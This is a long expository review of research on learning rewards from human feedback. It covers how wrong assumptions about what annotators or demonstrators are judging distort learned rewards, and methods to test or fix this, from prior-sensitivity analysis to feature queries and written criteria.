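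In the proof, a robot does best when its assumption is correct, so the first combination is at least as good as the second, and the third is at least as good as the fourth. A teacher chooses behaviour that helps a robot that expects literal behaviour at least as much as ordinary behaviour would, so the second is at least as good as the third. Wrongly expecting teaching (the fourth) is therefore never better than wrongly expecting literal behaviour (the second), and it may be worse.

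They tested this on demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people in 2016. Participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour could be safe or dangerous. Some earned points only for their own path. Others knew that another person would learn from their path and that they would also earn that person's points. The second group visited more of the safe colours and sometimes looped over safe tiles, as teachers would. As the theorem predicts, robots that expected teaching did worse with literal people than robots that expected literal demonstrations did with teachers.

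Surprisingly, the literal-minded robot also did slightly better with the people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that people teach inconsistently. The teaching model fit only 70% of these people better than the literal model did. But when Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the robot that expected teaching still did better, so people must also have differed from the teaching model in other ways.

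A model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour predicted the teachers' actions much better, but it didn't help the robot infer the reward. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a small example. One model makes nine observations four times as probable as another does, but gives a lower probability to the true explanations behind them, 12.5% against 14.8%. It predicts better because of signals that only one explanation could have produced, which both models already interpret correctly. It interprets the ambiguous signal less accurately. A designer who improves a feedback model by testing how well it predicts clicks may therefore end up with a worse reward.

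These results are evidence against relying on Wentworth's communication prior alone, because it assumes that people choose signals to be understood. A learner that stays uncertain about the person's teaching strategy, like the one that sorted screws, might recover from a wrong assumption.

The literal assumption is also often wrong. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) found in *People Teach with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* that people strongly tend to use rewards and punishments to signal what they want the learner to do. A learner that tries to maximize the sum of these signals misreads them, which is why agents in earlier experiments walked in circles to collect praise.

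People may also choose differently when their choices train an AI system. In *The Consequences of AI Training on Human Decision-Making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) asked people to accept or reject proposed splits of a sum of money. Those who knew that their answers would train an AI to propose splits changed their answers to teach it to be fair, even when they would not benefit. Their rejections were partly judgements of the current offer and partly lessons about future offers. A learner that treats such a rejection only as a judgement of the offer will overestimate how much money people would normally give up to avoid an unfair split. The change persisted when the same people later repeated the task knowing that their answers would not train anything, so telling people that their answers will not be used for training may not restore their ordinary behaviour.

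## Testing the assumption against the data

A developer can detect some wrong assumptions about feedback by examining the feedback itself, before training a policy on the learned reward. The most direct way is to test which assumption best predicts what people do next.

### Predicting feedback the learner has not seen

Suppose a developer has a short list of possible evaluation targets. The developer sets some of the feedback aside and fits the reward parameters θ to the rest, once for each target z. The score for a target is then

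held-out log loss = −average of log p(f | fitted θ, z)

where the average runs over the feedback f that the developer set aside. Lower is better. The score has to come from new feedback because a flexible enough model can fit the accidents in the old.

Knox and colleagues ran a similar test when they compared regret with partial return, but they had taught their participants the true reward function and didn't have to fit one. A developer usually has to fit the reward function, and a wrong one can then compensate for a wrong target. In the earlier voting example, 90% of votes on a curt answer were negative. The table shows the scores of two explanations of those votes, first on further votes on the same answer and then on votes on a polite version, where 10% are negative.

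| Explanation | Log loss, curt answer | Log loss, polite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Users judged the content, which is bad | 0.33 | 2.08 |
| Users judged the tone | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The usual practice is to split the data at random, which produces a test set that resembles the training set. This kind of split is the least likely to reveal a wrong assumption about what people meant to evaluate. Holding out whole situations or whole groups of people tests the assumption more strictly.

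Some competing assumptions about what the human evaluated fit any dataset equally well. Partial return and regret are an example if the learner fits an unconstrained score to each step of behaviour, because they then differ only in how the agent should use the scores, and log loss doesn't measure that.

The test also favours a model that has learned a bias shared by the new feedback. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that held-out agreement can't reveal a distortion if the same affected people supplied the held-out labels. Suppose stress leads annotators to choose a reassuring reply 53% of the time when they would otherwise choose it 50% of the time. A reward model that has absorbed the shift gets a log loss of 0.6913 on their new labels, which is better than the 0.6931 of a model that has not. Even without a shared bias, a model of people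 that predicts their behaviour better can still lead to a worse reward, as Milli and Dragan's result shows.

### Changing the prior over intent

When several targets predict the feedback equally well, the prior over intent decides between them. A developer can find out how much depends on it by refitting with different priors, which statisticians call prior-sensitivity analysis:

1. List the possible targets and write down a feedback model for each.
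2. Choose several priors that informed people might defend, including some that put all the probability on one target.
3. Fit the reward again under each prior, using the same feedback.
4. Train a policy on each learned reward, or use each reward to rank the same set of behaviours.
5. Score every policy under every learned reward, to see how much the developer would lose by having picked the wrong prior.

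The rewards need a common scale for the last step, because feedback doesn't determine their units. One option is to rescale each reward so that the starting policy scores 0 and the best policy for that reward scores 1. Training also varies from run to run, so the developer should repeat it with the same prior and count only differences larger than those between the repeated runs.

The fourth and fifth steps matter because a learned reward can change a lot without changing what the agent should do. Once the curt answer has received so many votes that more would make no difference, the developer can replace its content. Doing so gains 1 if the content was bad. If the content was good, it loses 2 or 0.5, depending on how much harm a worse answer would do.

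| Prior that votes are about content | Belief that the content is bad | Expected gain from replacing it, if a mistake costs 2 | Expected gain, if a mistake costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

If the loss from a mistake is 0.5, the developer should replace the content under any of these priors, without needing to settle what the votes were about. If the loss is 2, the decision changes at a prior of 0.5. Two developers who disagree about users' intentions would then do opposite things with the same data, so reporting either decision without its prior would be misleading.

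Repeating the analysis with increasing amounts of the feedback also helps. In Losey and O'Malley's screw-sorting task, learners recovered from a wrong prior as examples accumulated. If the answers converge as feedback is added, the developer needs more of the same data. Here they stay apart, so the developer needs a different kind of data, such as votes on the polite version.

Agreement across priors is weaker evidence than it looks, because every prior covers the same list of possible targets. If the true target is missing from the list, all the fits may agree and be wrong. The impossibility result for inferring preferences from behaviour means that no set of priors can be complete without further assumptions. The analysis can show that a conclusion depends on the prior, but it can't rule out dependence on assumptions that all the priors share.

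### Asking whether anything on the list fits

A robot can sometimes detect that none of the rewards it can represent explains a person's behavior well. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) do this with β, the parameter for how reliably a person picks better options. Designers normally fix β in advance, but here the robot infers it together with the reward. The estimate is high for a reward that makes the person look competent. When it is low for every reward the robot can represent, the person probably cares about something the robot has no feature for.

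The robot can infer only the product of β and the reward from choices, so it has to fix the size of the reward weights to estimate β.

The full calculation is too slow for a robot that must respond while someone is pushing it. For physical corrections, Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β from how much effort the person wasted:

β = k / (2λ · (effort of the actual push − effort of the smallest push with the same effect))

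"Effect" means the change in the features that the robot knows about, and effort is the squared size of the push. The number k counts the dimensions of the push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints, and λ sets how much people are assumed to dislike effort. As an invented example, suppose that the robot knows only about height, λ is 1, and a person pushes with an effort of 10. If they push a cup straight down towards the table and the smallest push that lowers it as far takes an effort of 9, β is 3.5. If they twist the cup upright and lower it slightly by accident, a push with an effort of 1 might have lowered it as far. β is then 0.39, because the person used much more effort than the change in height required.

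The robot converts β into q, the probability that its own features explain the push, and scales the lesson accordingly:

new weights = old weights + α · q · (Φ(wanted path) − Φ(planned path))

When q is 1, this is the ordinary update from Losey and colleagues' work. When q is 0.1, a push that would have raised the weight on closeness to the table by 0.4 raises it by 0.04.

To learn how β relates to q, Bobu and colleagues first told 12 people what to correct and collected single corrections from them. Estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature. The method therefore relies on an earlier set of pushes whose intentions the researchers knew, even though it is later used to detect unknown intentions.

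Another 12 people corrected a robot arm that was carrying a cup to a table. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants saw the path they should teach and worked with both a robot that estimated β and one that kept it fixed.

| Measure | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
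|---|---|---|
| Distance of the robot's behaviour from the correct behaviour, measured in features | No significant difference | Smaller when the robot estimated β |
| How far the reward weights wandered during learning | No significant difference | Less when the robot estimated β |

Participants also reported that the robot that estimated β learned fewer things they didn't want it to learn. They did not find it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because a robot that lacks a feature for the cup's angle can avoid learning the wrong thing from a twist, but it still can't learn to hold the cup upright.

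A high β, however, can be badly misleading. In a separate study, 12 people guided the arm past a laptop while keeping the cup away from their own bodies. The robot had a feature for distance from the laptop but none for distance from a person, so β should have been low. It was low from one starting position. From another, some people's paths happened to stay clear of the laptop too, and the robot inferred with high confidence that those people were protecting the laptop. A wrong target that fits the data well is the most dangerous case, and the check failed to detect it here.

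The opposite error also occurred, with the robot left unsure about a feature that was right. Its feature for closeness to the table favoured lowering the cup to table height at once and sliding it along. People told to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, so single demonstrations seemed to fit the feature poorly. All 12 demonstrations together gave the right answer. Bobu and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. They also warn that a robot with a richer set of possible rewards will nearly always find one that fits. The reward model of a chatbot is a large neural network, so a problem is much less likely to show up as a low β there than on a robot with three features.

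### Whether the annotator had a judgement to report

All these checks assume that the person judged something. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often have no preference to report, as survey researchers have found with political questions since the 1960s. *Position* distinguishes four kinds of response. The table gives an example of each from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In every example, one person gave different scores to identical replies to the same message.

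| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Reply and its scores | Cases, of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference at all | A routine greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stood out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
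| Genuine preference | A real view, here still unsettled | Agreement with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests to distinguish genuine preferences from non-attitudes and constructed preferences. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the two options, or compare a person's answers to different items involving the same value. People with genuine preferences should answer consistently. Poor consistency over time suggests a non-attitude, while sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference.

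When the feedback is a choice between two options, retesting a few items won't distinguish a weak preference from no preference. Someone who picks at random will repeat their choice 50% of the time, and a Boltzmann-rational person who picks the better option 73% of the time, as in the first example in the introduction, will repeat theirs only 61% of the time. Someone who picks the better option 95% of the time will repeat their choice 91% of the time.

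The 44 cases can't show how common each kind of response is, because the researchers selected only pairs of scores at least 15 points apart. They also classified the cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, which helps explain why every inconsistency about a greeting counted as a non-attitude. Some of these inconsistencies could instead come from a change in the evaluation target. A person with stable standards might give a greeting 100 for politeness on one occasion and 10 on another because it follows a string of unhelpful replies. A retest flags non-attitudes and changed targets in the same way, but a better account of the target would make the feedback usable only in the second case.

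Ghafouri and colleagues examined the effect of wording using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. One researcher judged that three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words. A person's two scores for such a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

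Such differences matter for training only if they don't cancel out. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost the same, at 48 and 49. For the two reactor requests, the averages were 80 and 65. Adding annotators would smooth out the individual differences on the software question, but it wouldn't remove the 15-point gap between the reactor requests.

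### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests. They write in the abstract that the removal moved average ratings by about 13 points, but in their analysis 13.19 points is the gap between annotators below and above the median for inconsistency. If the two groups are equal, dropping the less consistent one would move the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points.

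These figures rest on a different measure from the retest. PluriHarms has no repeated items, so the researchers grouped requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected from random groups of the same person's ratings

A low value means that the person rated everything in a theme alike. They may have a firm view, or they may not have distinguished between the requests. Suppose a theme contains two requests for safety advice and two for instructions to cause harm. Someone who gives all four a 90 looks consistent, while someone who gives 10, 20, 90 and 100 looks inconsistent, though the second person has read the requests more closely. People who make such distinctions would also give lower ratings on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more inconsistent annotators rated content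 as less harmful. They interpret this as a bias that comes with unstable judgement, but the data would also fit if those annotators were distinguishing more carefully between requests.

The 18.6% figure is therefore good evidence that the choice of annotators changes the labels, but not that the filtered labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model. Developers also couldn't easily screen annotators in advance, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency.

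### Steady answers to a different question

An annotator can pass every consistency test and still mislead the learner by consistently applying a different meaning from the one the learner assumes. Suppose the instructions ask which reply is more helpful. One person takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both keep to their reading. Each makes the same choices when asked again, regardless of wording or order, and is consistent across items. Consistency tests miss the difference between them because they compare each person's answers only with that person's other answers.

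Psychologists say that a survey question has *measurement invariance* if it measures the same thing in every group that answers it. To find questions that don't, they use *differential item functioning* analysis. They match people from different groups on the quality being measured, then check whether the matched people answer the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this method for feedback data but did not use it.

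A developer could test the assumption by including some pairs of replies where one is better on any reading of "helpful", and others where different readings favor different replies. The following choices are invented.

| Pair of replies | Group A chooses the first | Group B chooses the first |
|---|---|---|
| Informative and kind, or neither | 95% | 95% |
| Informative but cold, or kind but vague | 90% | 30% |

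The first row shows that both groups pay attention and can recognise a good reply. The second can't then be a matter of carelessness. A standard way to test it is to fit

log-odds of choosing the informative reply = a + b · (score on the clear pairs) + c · (group)

and ask whether c differs from zero. Here c is about 3 in size, which is very large. If the developer had pooled the two groups in equal numbers, 60% would have chosen the informative reply, and a Bradley–Terry model would have learned a mild preference for it that neither group has.

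A difference between the groups may mean that they read the question differently, or that they agree "helpful" means whatever serves this user best but disagree about what that is. A developer should reword the question in the first case and represent both sets of values in the second. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understood the criteria. The analysis also depends on comparing the right groups. If each group contains a similar mix of readings, c will be close to zero. It will also be close to zero if all the annotators share the same unintended reading.

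### Annotators who change during the work

The same person may also judge differently as working conditions wear on them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this a *rater state shift*. Their hypothesis is that prolonged stress or exposure to distressing material leads annotators to favour replies that reassure at once and put off practical advice. If a fraction f of the labels come from people in this state, and it changes the probability of choosing the reassuring reply by δ, then

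observed probability = ordinary probability + f · δ

With f at 20% and δ at 0.15, the observed probability moves from 50% to 53%. More labels from the same workforce would not reduce this shift, and the learned reward would favour reassurance by 0.12. Policy optimisation can magnify this small difference. At the ideal optimum, the odds of the reassuring reply rise by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

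Shared conditions also reduce the amount of information in a dataset. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent people.

A developer with timestamps and annotator identities could look for these shifts directly. Annotators' choices might drift during a session, change after a run of distressing prompts, or change for many people at once when a manager revises the guidelines. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's audit is for outsiders, who don't have these records. It checks chatbots' replies to 200 prompts, some neutral and some about grief, abuse or loneliness, for early and unconditional reassurance that appears mainly in reply to distress.

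The paper proposes the audit but reports no results from it. Its pilot study would compare three training stages of one small open model to test whether the measurements are reliable. Even a successful pilot would not show that annotators' stress had affected the model, because a developer may also have trained for warmth on purpose. The evidence that annotators are stressed comes mainly from content moderators, who do related work under similar contracts.

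### The limits of simulated feedback

Researchers often use a program to generate the feedback so that they don't have to pay annotators. This is a fair way to test whether an algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but it can't test whether they hold for people. A learner that fits the same formula the program uses is correct by construction, and for that reason alone it would do better than any other learner on held-out feedback.

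Testing with a more sophisticated simulator is still circular. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), the simulated person is a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scores two replies, and the program uses the Bradley–Terry formula to draw a choice between them. The paper argues that the results are more likely to carry over to people because this model is much larger than the ones in training and so makes complex choices. That may be true of what the simulated person values, but the formula still turns those values into choices, so this person never judges yesterday's reply instead of the current one, overlooks an error or interprets "helpful" differently.

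*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on anyone other than the authors. Of those that had, 41% included non-experts. The survey covers research on robots and games and excludes work on language models, where human labels are much more common.

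Muslimani and Taylor tested their method on 16 people, and in one of two tasks it performed about as well with human teachers as with simulated ones. But they told participants which kind of clip to prefer, such as one in which a pole swung higher. This is a sensible way to test an algorithm, but it removes most of the uncertainty about what people were judging.

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) let eight people choose how many classes to use when rating clips of robots. The raters chose anywhere from 4 to 12, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar scores on the task's built-in reward. The simulated ratings had none of this variation because they sorted clips into classes by the built-in reward. Yet agents trained on the human ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on the simulated ones, which is an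 encouraging sign that the algorithm can tolerate messy ratings. However, the researchers scored both sets of agents by the built-in reward. If people's ratings departed from it because they valued something else, as Kharyal and colleagues suggest, a high score doesn't show whether the agents did what those people wanted.

Simulation is more informative when the program deliberately breaks the learner's assumption. Knox and colleagues gave preferences generated from partial return to a learner that assumed regret, and vice versa. A developer can likewise simulate late clicks, misread criteria or hidden errors and measure how far the trained policy falls short. The results show which mistakes would harm the policy enough to justify checking for them with real annotators.

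## Asking or training people so that the target is known

A developer can collect feedback in a way that settles in advance what people are judging, instead of working it out afterwards. Knox, Stone and Breazeal did this for timing by giving trainers separate buttons for Nexi's past and intended actions. More recent work tries to do the same for measures of quality and for criteria.

### Teaching people the assumed measure

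Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people can learn to judge clips by the quantity that a learning algorithm assumes they use. They taught every participant the rewards in the delivery-van game from Knox and colleagues' 2022 study. They then tried to steer some people towards partial return, the reward collected during the clip, and others towards regret, the shortfall from the best possible driving. The two measures favour different clips if, for example, one van picks up a coin while driving away from the destination and another drives towards the destination without finding a coin.

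They compared each steered group with a control group, and tried three kinds of steering:

- They displayed the partial return or regret beside each clip, without telling people to use it. This experiment had 39 people in the partial-return group, 43 in the regret group and 42 in the control group.
- They trained people to calculate the quantity. Participants practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on 12 of them, and then judged 50 more pairs without help. Each group had 10 people.
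- They changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret). Each group had nine people.

They also repeated the training experiment and tested people in a new game, in which a spaceship flies to Earth and the rewards are different. The table shows how often people chose the clip that was better as measured by the intended quantity.

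| Kind of steering | Partial return, control → steered | Regret, control → steered |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

All the shifts towards partial return were statistically significant. For regret, the only significant effects came from displaying the quantity and from training in the same game. The smaller experiments are weaker evidence than these results suggest, because the tests treated each choice as independent even though each person made about 50. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 people from the first training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment, mostly people who had not understood the game or paid too little attention. The trained groups answered a more pointed question than the control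 group, such as which path had the highest "score so far", so some of the effect may come from the wording.

Displaying the quantity can change people's choices a great deal, but it isn't practical because it requires the true reward function. A developer who had that function wouldn't need feedback.

Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out, and participants did report more trouble concentrating. The control group's preferences already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement. A developer who wants judgements of regret may therefore do about as well without training people, by asking which clip they prefer and assuming that their answers reflect regret.

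A new question can also steer people towards the wrong target. In another version of the game, tunnels moved the van to a random place, so a good decision could have a bad outcome. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to judge by the change in expected return, which takes the outcome into account. The question had no significant effect on how well that quantity predicted people's choices, but it moved those choices significantly towards regret.

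### Whether better agreement gives a better reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then fitted rewards to people's choices, using the quantity they had steered people towards, and counted how often the resulting policy was near-optimal. Displaying the quantity and changing the question both helped, whichever quantity they used. Training in the van game helped with regret but made the results worse with partial return, even though people had learned to judge partial return well.

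At least part of the cause was that the chosen clips included too few early endings, which are needed to learn from judgements of partial return. Adding 50 artificial comparisons with early endings improved the results. Even when the target is known, judgements of it can lack information needed for learning.

Some rewards also improved even when people's choices had not moved closer to the intended quantity, as with regret in the new game. The researchers judged these improvements by eye from performance curves, so some may be due to chance.

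### Whether training changes what people value

One objection is that this kind of training shapes people's preferences instead of measuring them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that it changes only how people use their reward function to make choices, not the reward function itself. This was true by design in their experiments, because the researchers told participants how much each outcome was worth. The experiments therefore can't show whether similar training would change someone's own values, such as how much they care about honesty in a chatbot.

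Participants' opinions of the rules somewhat support the reply. After training in the van game, people rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average rating was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. Many people in the partial-return group had evidently learned to apply the rule without coming to agree with it.

The drawback is that their choices no longer show which path they think is better. This is harmless if the learner interprets the choices as judgements of partial return, but another developer who reuses the data under a different assumption will learn the wrong reward. The drawback is more serious when the question contains a value judgement. If asking about "better decision-making" leads people to favour caution, the learner will attribute to them a preference that came from the question.

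### Asking which features mattered

A comparison shows which option someone prefers but not why. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, add questions about the reasons. In their main example, people choose between two mushrooms that have six features, including colour, smell and weight. They pick the better mushroom, say which one has the better colour, the better smell and so on, and describe in words what mattered. The learner then minimises

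(1 − w) · (error in predicting choices of mushrooms) + w · (error in predicting choices of features)

Both errors come from the Bradley–Terry model. Setting w to 0.5 worked best. The method assumes that an option's value is the sum of its features' values. Peng and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail, since someone may prefer footballs to basketballs without caring about size or bounciness.

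The learner treats any feature the person doesn't mention as irrelevant to the choice. If someone prefers mushroom A to mushroom B because of its colour, the learner swaps the two mushrooms' weights and assumes the person would still prefer A. If c is A's advantage in colour and d is its advantage in weight, the real choice is evidence about c + d and the artificial one is evidence about c − d. The person is most likely to choose A both times when d is 0, so the learner moves the value it assigns to weight towards zero. If the mushrooms also differ in the other four features, one real comparison yields 31 artificial ones.

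This is efficient if people mention everything that matters. If they give only their main reason, the learner will wrongly discard the minor ones. Sumers and colleagues' pragmatic learner could make the same mistake. Peng and colleagues limit the problem by swapping values only between the two options the person saw, which leaves features that were equal in both unchanged.

In simulations and in a study with 36 people, the full method learned more accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning, especially when only a few features mattered. It also did better with real people's written descriptions of their flight preferences. But the researchers told participants in the mushroom study exactly how much each feature was worth, and people who have to work out their own reasons may report them less accurately. The swap is also harder to make in chatbot replies, since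 changing a reply's tone usually changes other things too.

### Asking only about the unclear feature

Asking about every feature is wasteful if only one is unclear. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, try to find the unclear feature from a person's demonstrations. Suppose someone guides a robot arm that is carrying coffee. They always keep the cup upright, but they pass a laptop at widely varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup. The feedback model shows why the demonstrations can't settle this:

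P(demonstration) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · featureᵢ)

Here θᵢ is how much the person values feature i, and βᵢ is how reliably they attended to it. If βᵢ is 0, every value of θᵢ fits equally well.

The method, called ASQ, compares how much each feature varies with how much it varies in simulated demonstrations that either control or ignore it. For each possible set of neglected features, it calculates

P(set | variation) ∝ P(set) · Π P(variation of feature i | neglected or not)

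A language model first removes features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the most probable set of remaining features, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When it fits the reward, it assumes that the person attended to the named features in the new demonstrations and to the other features in the old ones.

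Twelve people tested the method on a real robot arm. On a scale where the best and worst test behaviours differ by 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when the robot first acted out what it had learned so far. These changes were small and depended mainly on the assumption about attention. Without that assumption, the reward fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. The three ways of asking no longer differed significantly when the assumption was applied to all of them. Naming the feature apparently helped more by justifying the assumption than by producing better demonstrations.

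In this study, the robot always named the right feature, and participants knew that all the features mattered. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop, however, might make up a way of handling it because the robot asked. *Robots That Know What to Ask* suggests a possible extension in which the robot asks whether the feature matters before requesting demonstrations. The method also assumes that features vary independently, which is often untrue.

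### Choosing the most informative question

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replace the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about the features that the person demonstrated well, starts afresh on the neglected ones and assumes that irrelevant ones have values near zero. It then picks the pair of behaviours with the highest

information = uncertainty about the values now − average uncertainty after the answer

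The same rule could choose questions about the evaluation target. Suppose the curt chatbot answer has received many votes, mostly negative, and the prior odds were even between content and tone as the target. One more vote on that answer would provide 0 bits of information about the target, while a vote on the polite version would provide 0.48 bits. Settling a question with two equally likely answers takes 1 bit.

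In simulations, this approach earned 13% more reward than standard question selection after five questions and 11% more after ten. The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on, and it then interprets the answer as being only about that feature. In a study with 12 people, both the better starting point and the instruction significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked best together. As in the earlier study, the robot had the correct list of neglected features.

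In simulations with one neglected feature, an instruction naming that feature helped at first, but performance declined as the robot asked more questions. The answers showed how the person felt about the named feature but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot learns, but have not tested this.

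### Moving the object instead of the robot

Pushing a robot arm away from a laptop may also move it away from a cup beside the laptop, so it can be unclear which object the person was concerned about. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let the person edit a virtual scene instead. The robot repeats the same movement while the person moves objects until the movement is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the cup can't be the reason the movement became acceptable. The learner fits a feature whose value falls steadily from the start of the edit to the end.

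In a test with a laptop and a cup side by side, no model trained on corrections to the robot's arm could learn that only the laptop mattered. Among the models trained on edits to the scene, one that received each object's position relative to the robot's hand came close to the correct answer. Two that had to work out these relations themselves marked too wide an area as bad, and an existing method failed to connect the feature with the laptop.

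An edit identifies the object but not necessarily what was wrong with its position. Moving the laptop changes its distance from both the cup and the table's edge, and the person might have cared about either. Ngui and colleagues made all the edits themselves, so it is unknown whether other people would move only the object they had in mind. Their method has no rule for choosing which scenes to show.

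### Writing the criterion down

For chatbots and image generators, a developer can give annotators a written criterion and give the reward model the same words. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, train a reward model of the form

r̂(c, x, y)

where c is the criterion, x is the prompt and y is the output. The same two outputs can then have opposite labels under different criteria. Their test set has 3,725 comparisons of text, images, video, audio and 3D objects, and annotators could call a tie.

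A reward model that Jin and colleagues trained on 248,000 ordinary comparisons chose correctly in 58.7% of the test cases. Adding 69,000 comparisons with criteria raised this to 65.4%, though part of the gain may come from the additional data alone.

Written criteria still need interpreting. Three doctoral students wrote the criteria for the test set and labelled the comparisons. They discarded 23% of the items because the criteria were invalid, and then 15% because their labels conflicted. Some of the conflicts may have been careless mistakes, but others probably came from different readings of the same criterion. Discarding them makes the test cleaner, but it also removes cases needed to measure how often a written criterion leaves the target unclear.

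The training criteria have a different weakness, in that they are not evidence of what the people who first labelled the pairs of outputs in existing datasets had in mind. GPT-4o wrote the criteria after seeing those pairs, choosing for each a criterion that supported one of the two outputs. Such examples can still teach a model to apply a criterion, since one reply may actually be more concise than another.

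Annotators who are given a criterion may still judge by something else. A developer could check for this by showing them replies that are equally good by that criterion. Suppose annotators are asked to judge accuracy, and two replies are equally accurate but one is twice as long. They should call a tie. If 40% choose the longer reply and only 10% the shorter, length is affecting their judgement.

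When the reward model is used to train a chatbot, someone must also choose the criterion. Writing the criterion down shifts the discretion that Buyl and colleagues described from the annotator to the developer.

### What the extra information costs

Changing the question takes no extra time, but in the van game it reliably moved people only towards partial return. Training doubled the length of a session, adding about 15 minutes. That is 18 seconds per comparison for someone who makes 50 comparisons and less than a fifth of a second for someone who makes 5,000. Training could therefore add little to the time professional annotators spend on each comparison if its effects last, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test whether they do.

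Questions about features add work to every comparison. With six features, a person answers seven questions instead of one. In the mushroom study, people who answered these extra questions took longer and felt more frustrated than those who only compared mushrooms. People who also described their reasons did not differ significantly from the comparison-only group, which is surprising because they had the most to do. However, groups of 12 are too small to show that the extra work had no effect.

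Naming one feature takes a person very little effort, and it reduced the workload that participants reported in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Participants also rated answering these questions as far less physically demanding than giving new demonstrations (3.8 versus 31.7 out of 100), though the difference in overall workload was not significant. The reduction in effort depends on the robot having a short list of features and finding the right one to ask about.

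Most chatbot users won't sit through training or answer seven questions after a click. But a developer could ask a small random sample of them whether they were judging the content or the tone, and use the answers to set the prior over intent for everyone else. If 20% of clicks are about content, about 250 answers would usually be enough to estimate that share to within five percentage points. The estimate would be wrong if the users who respond differ from those who ignore the question, or misreport what they were judging.
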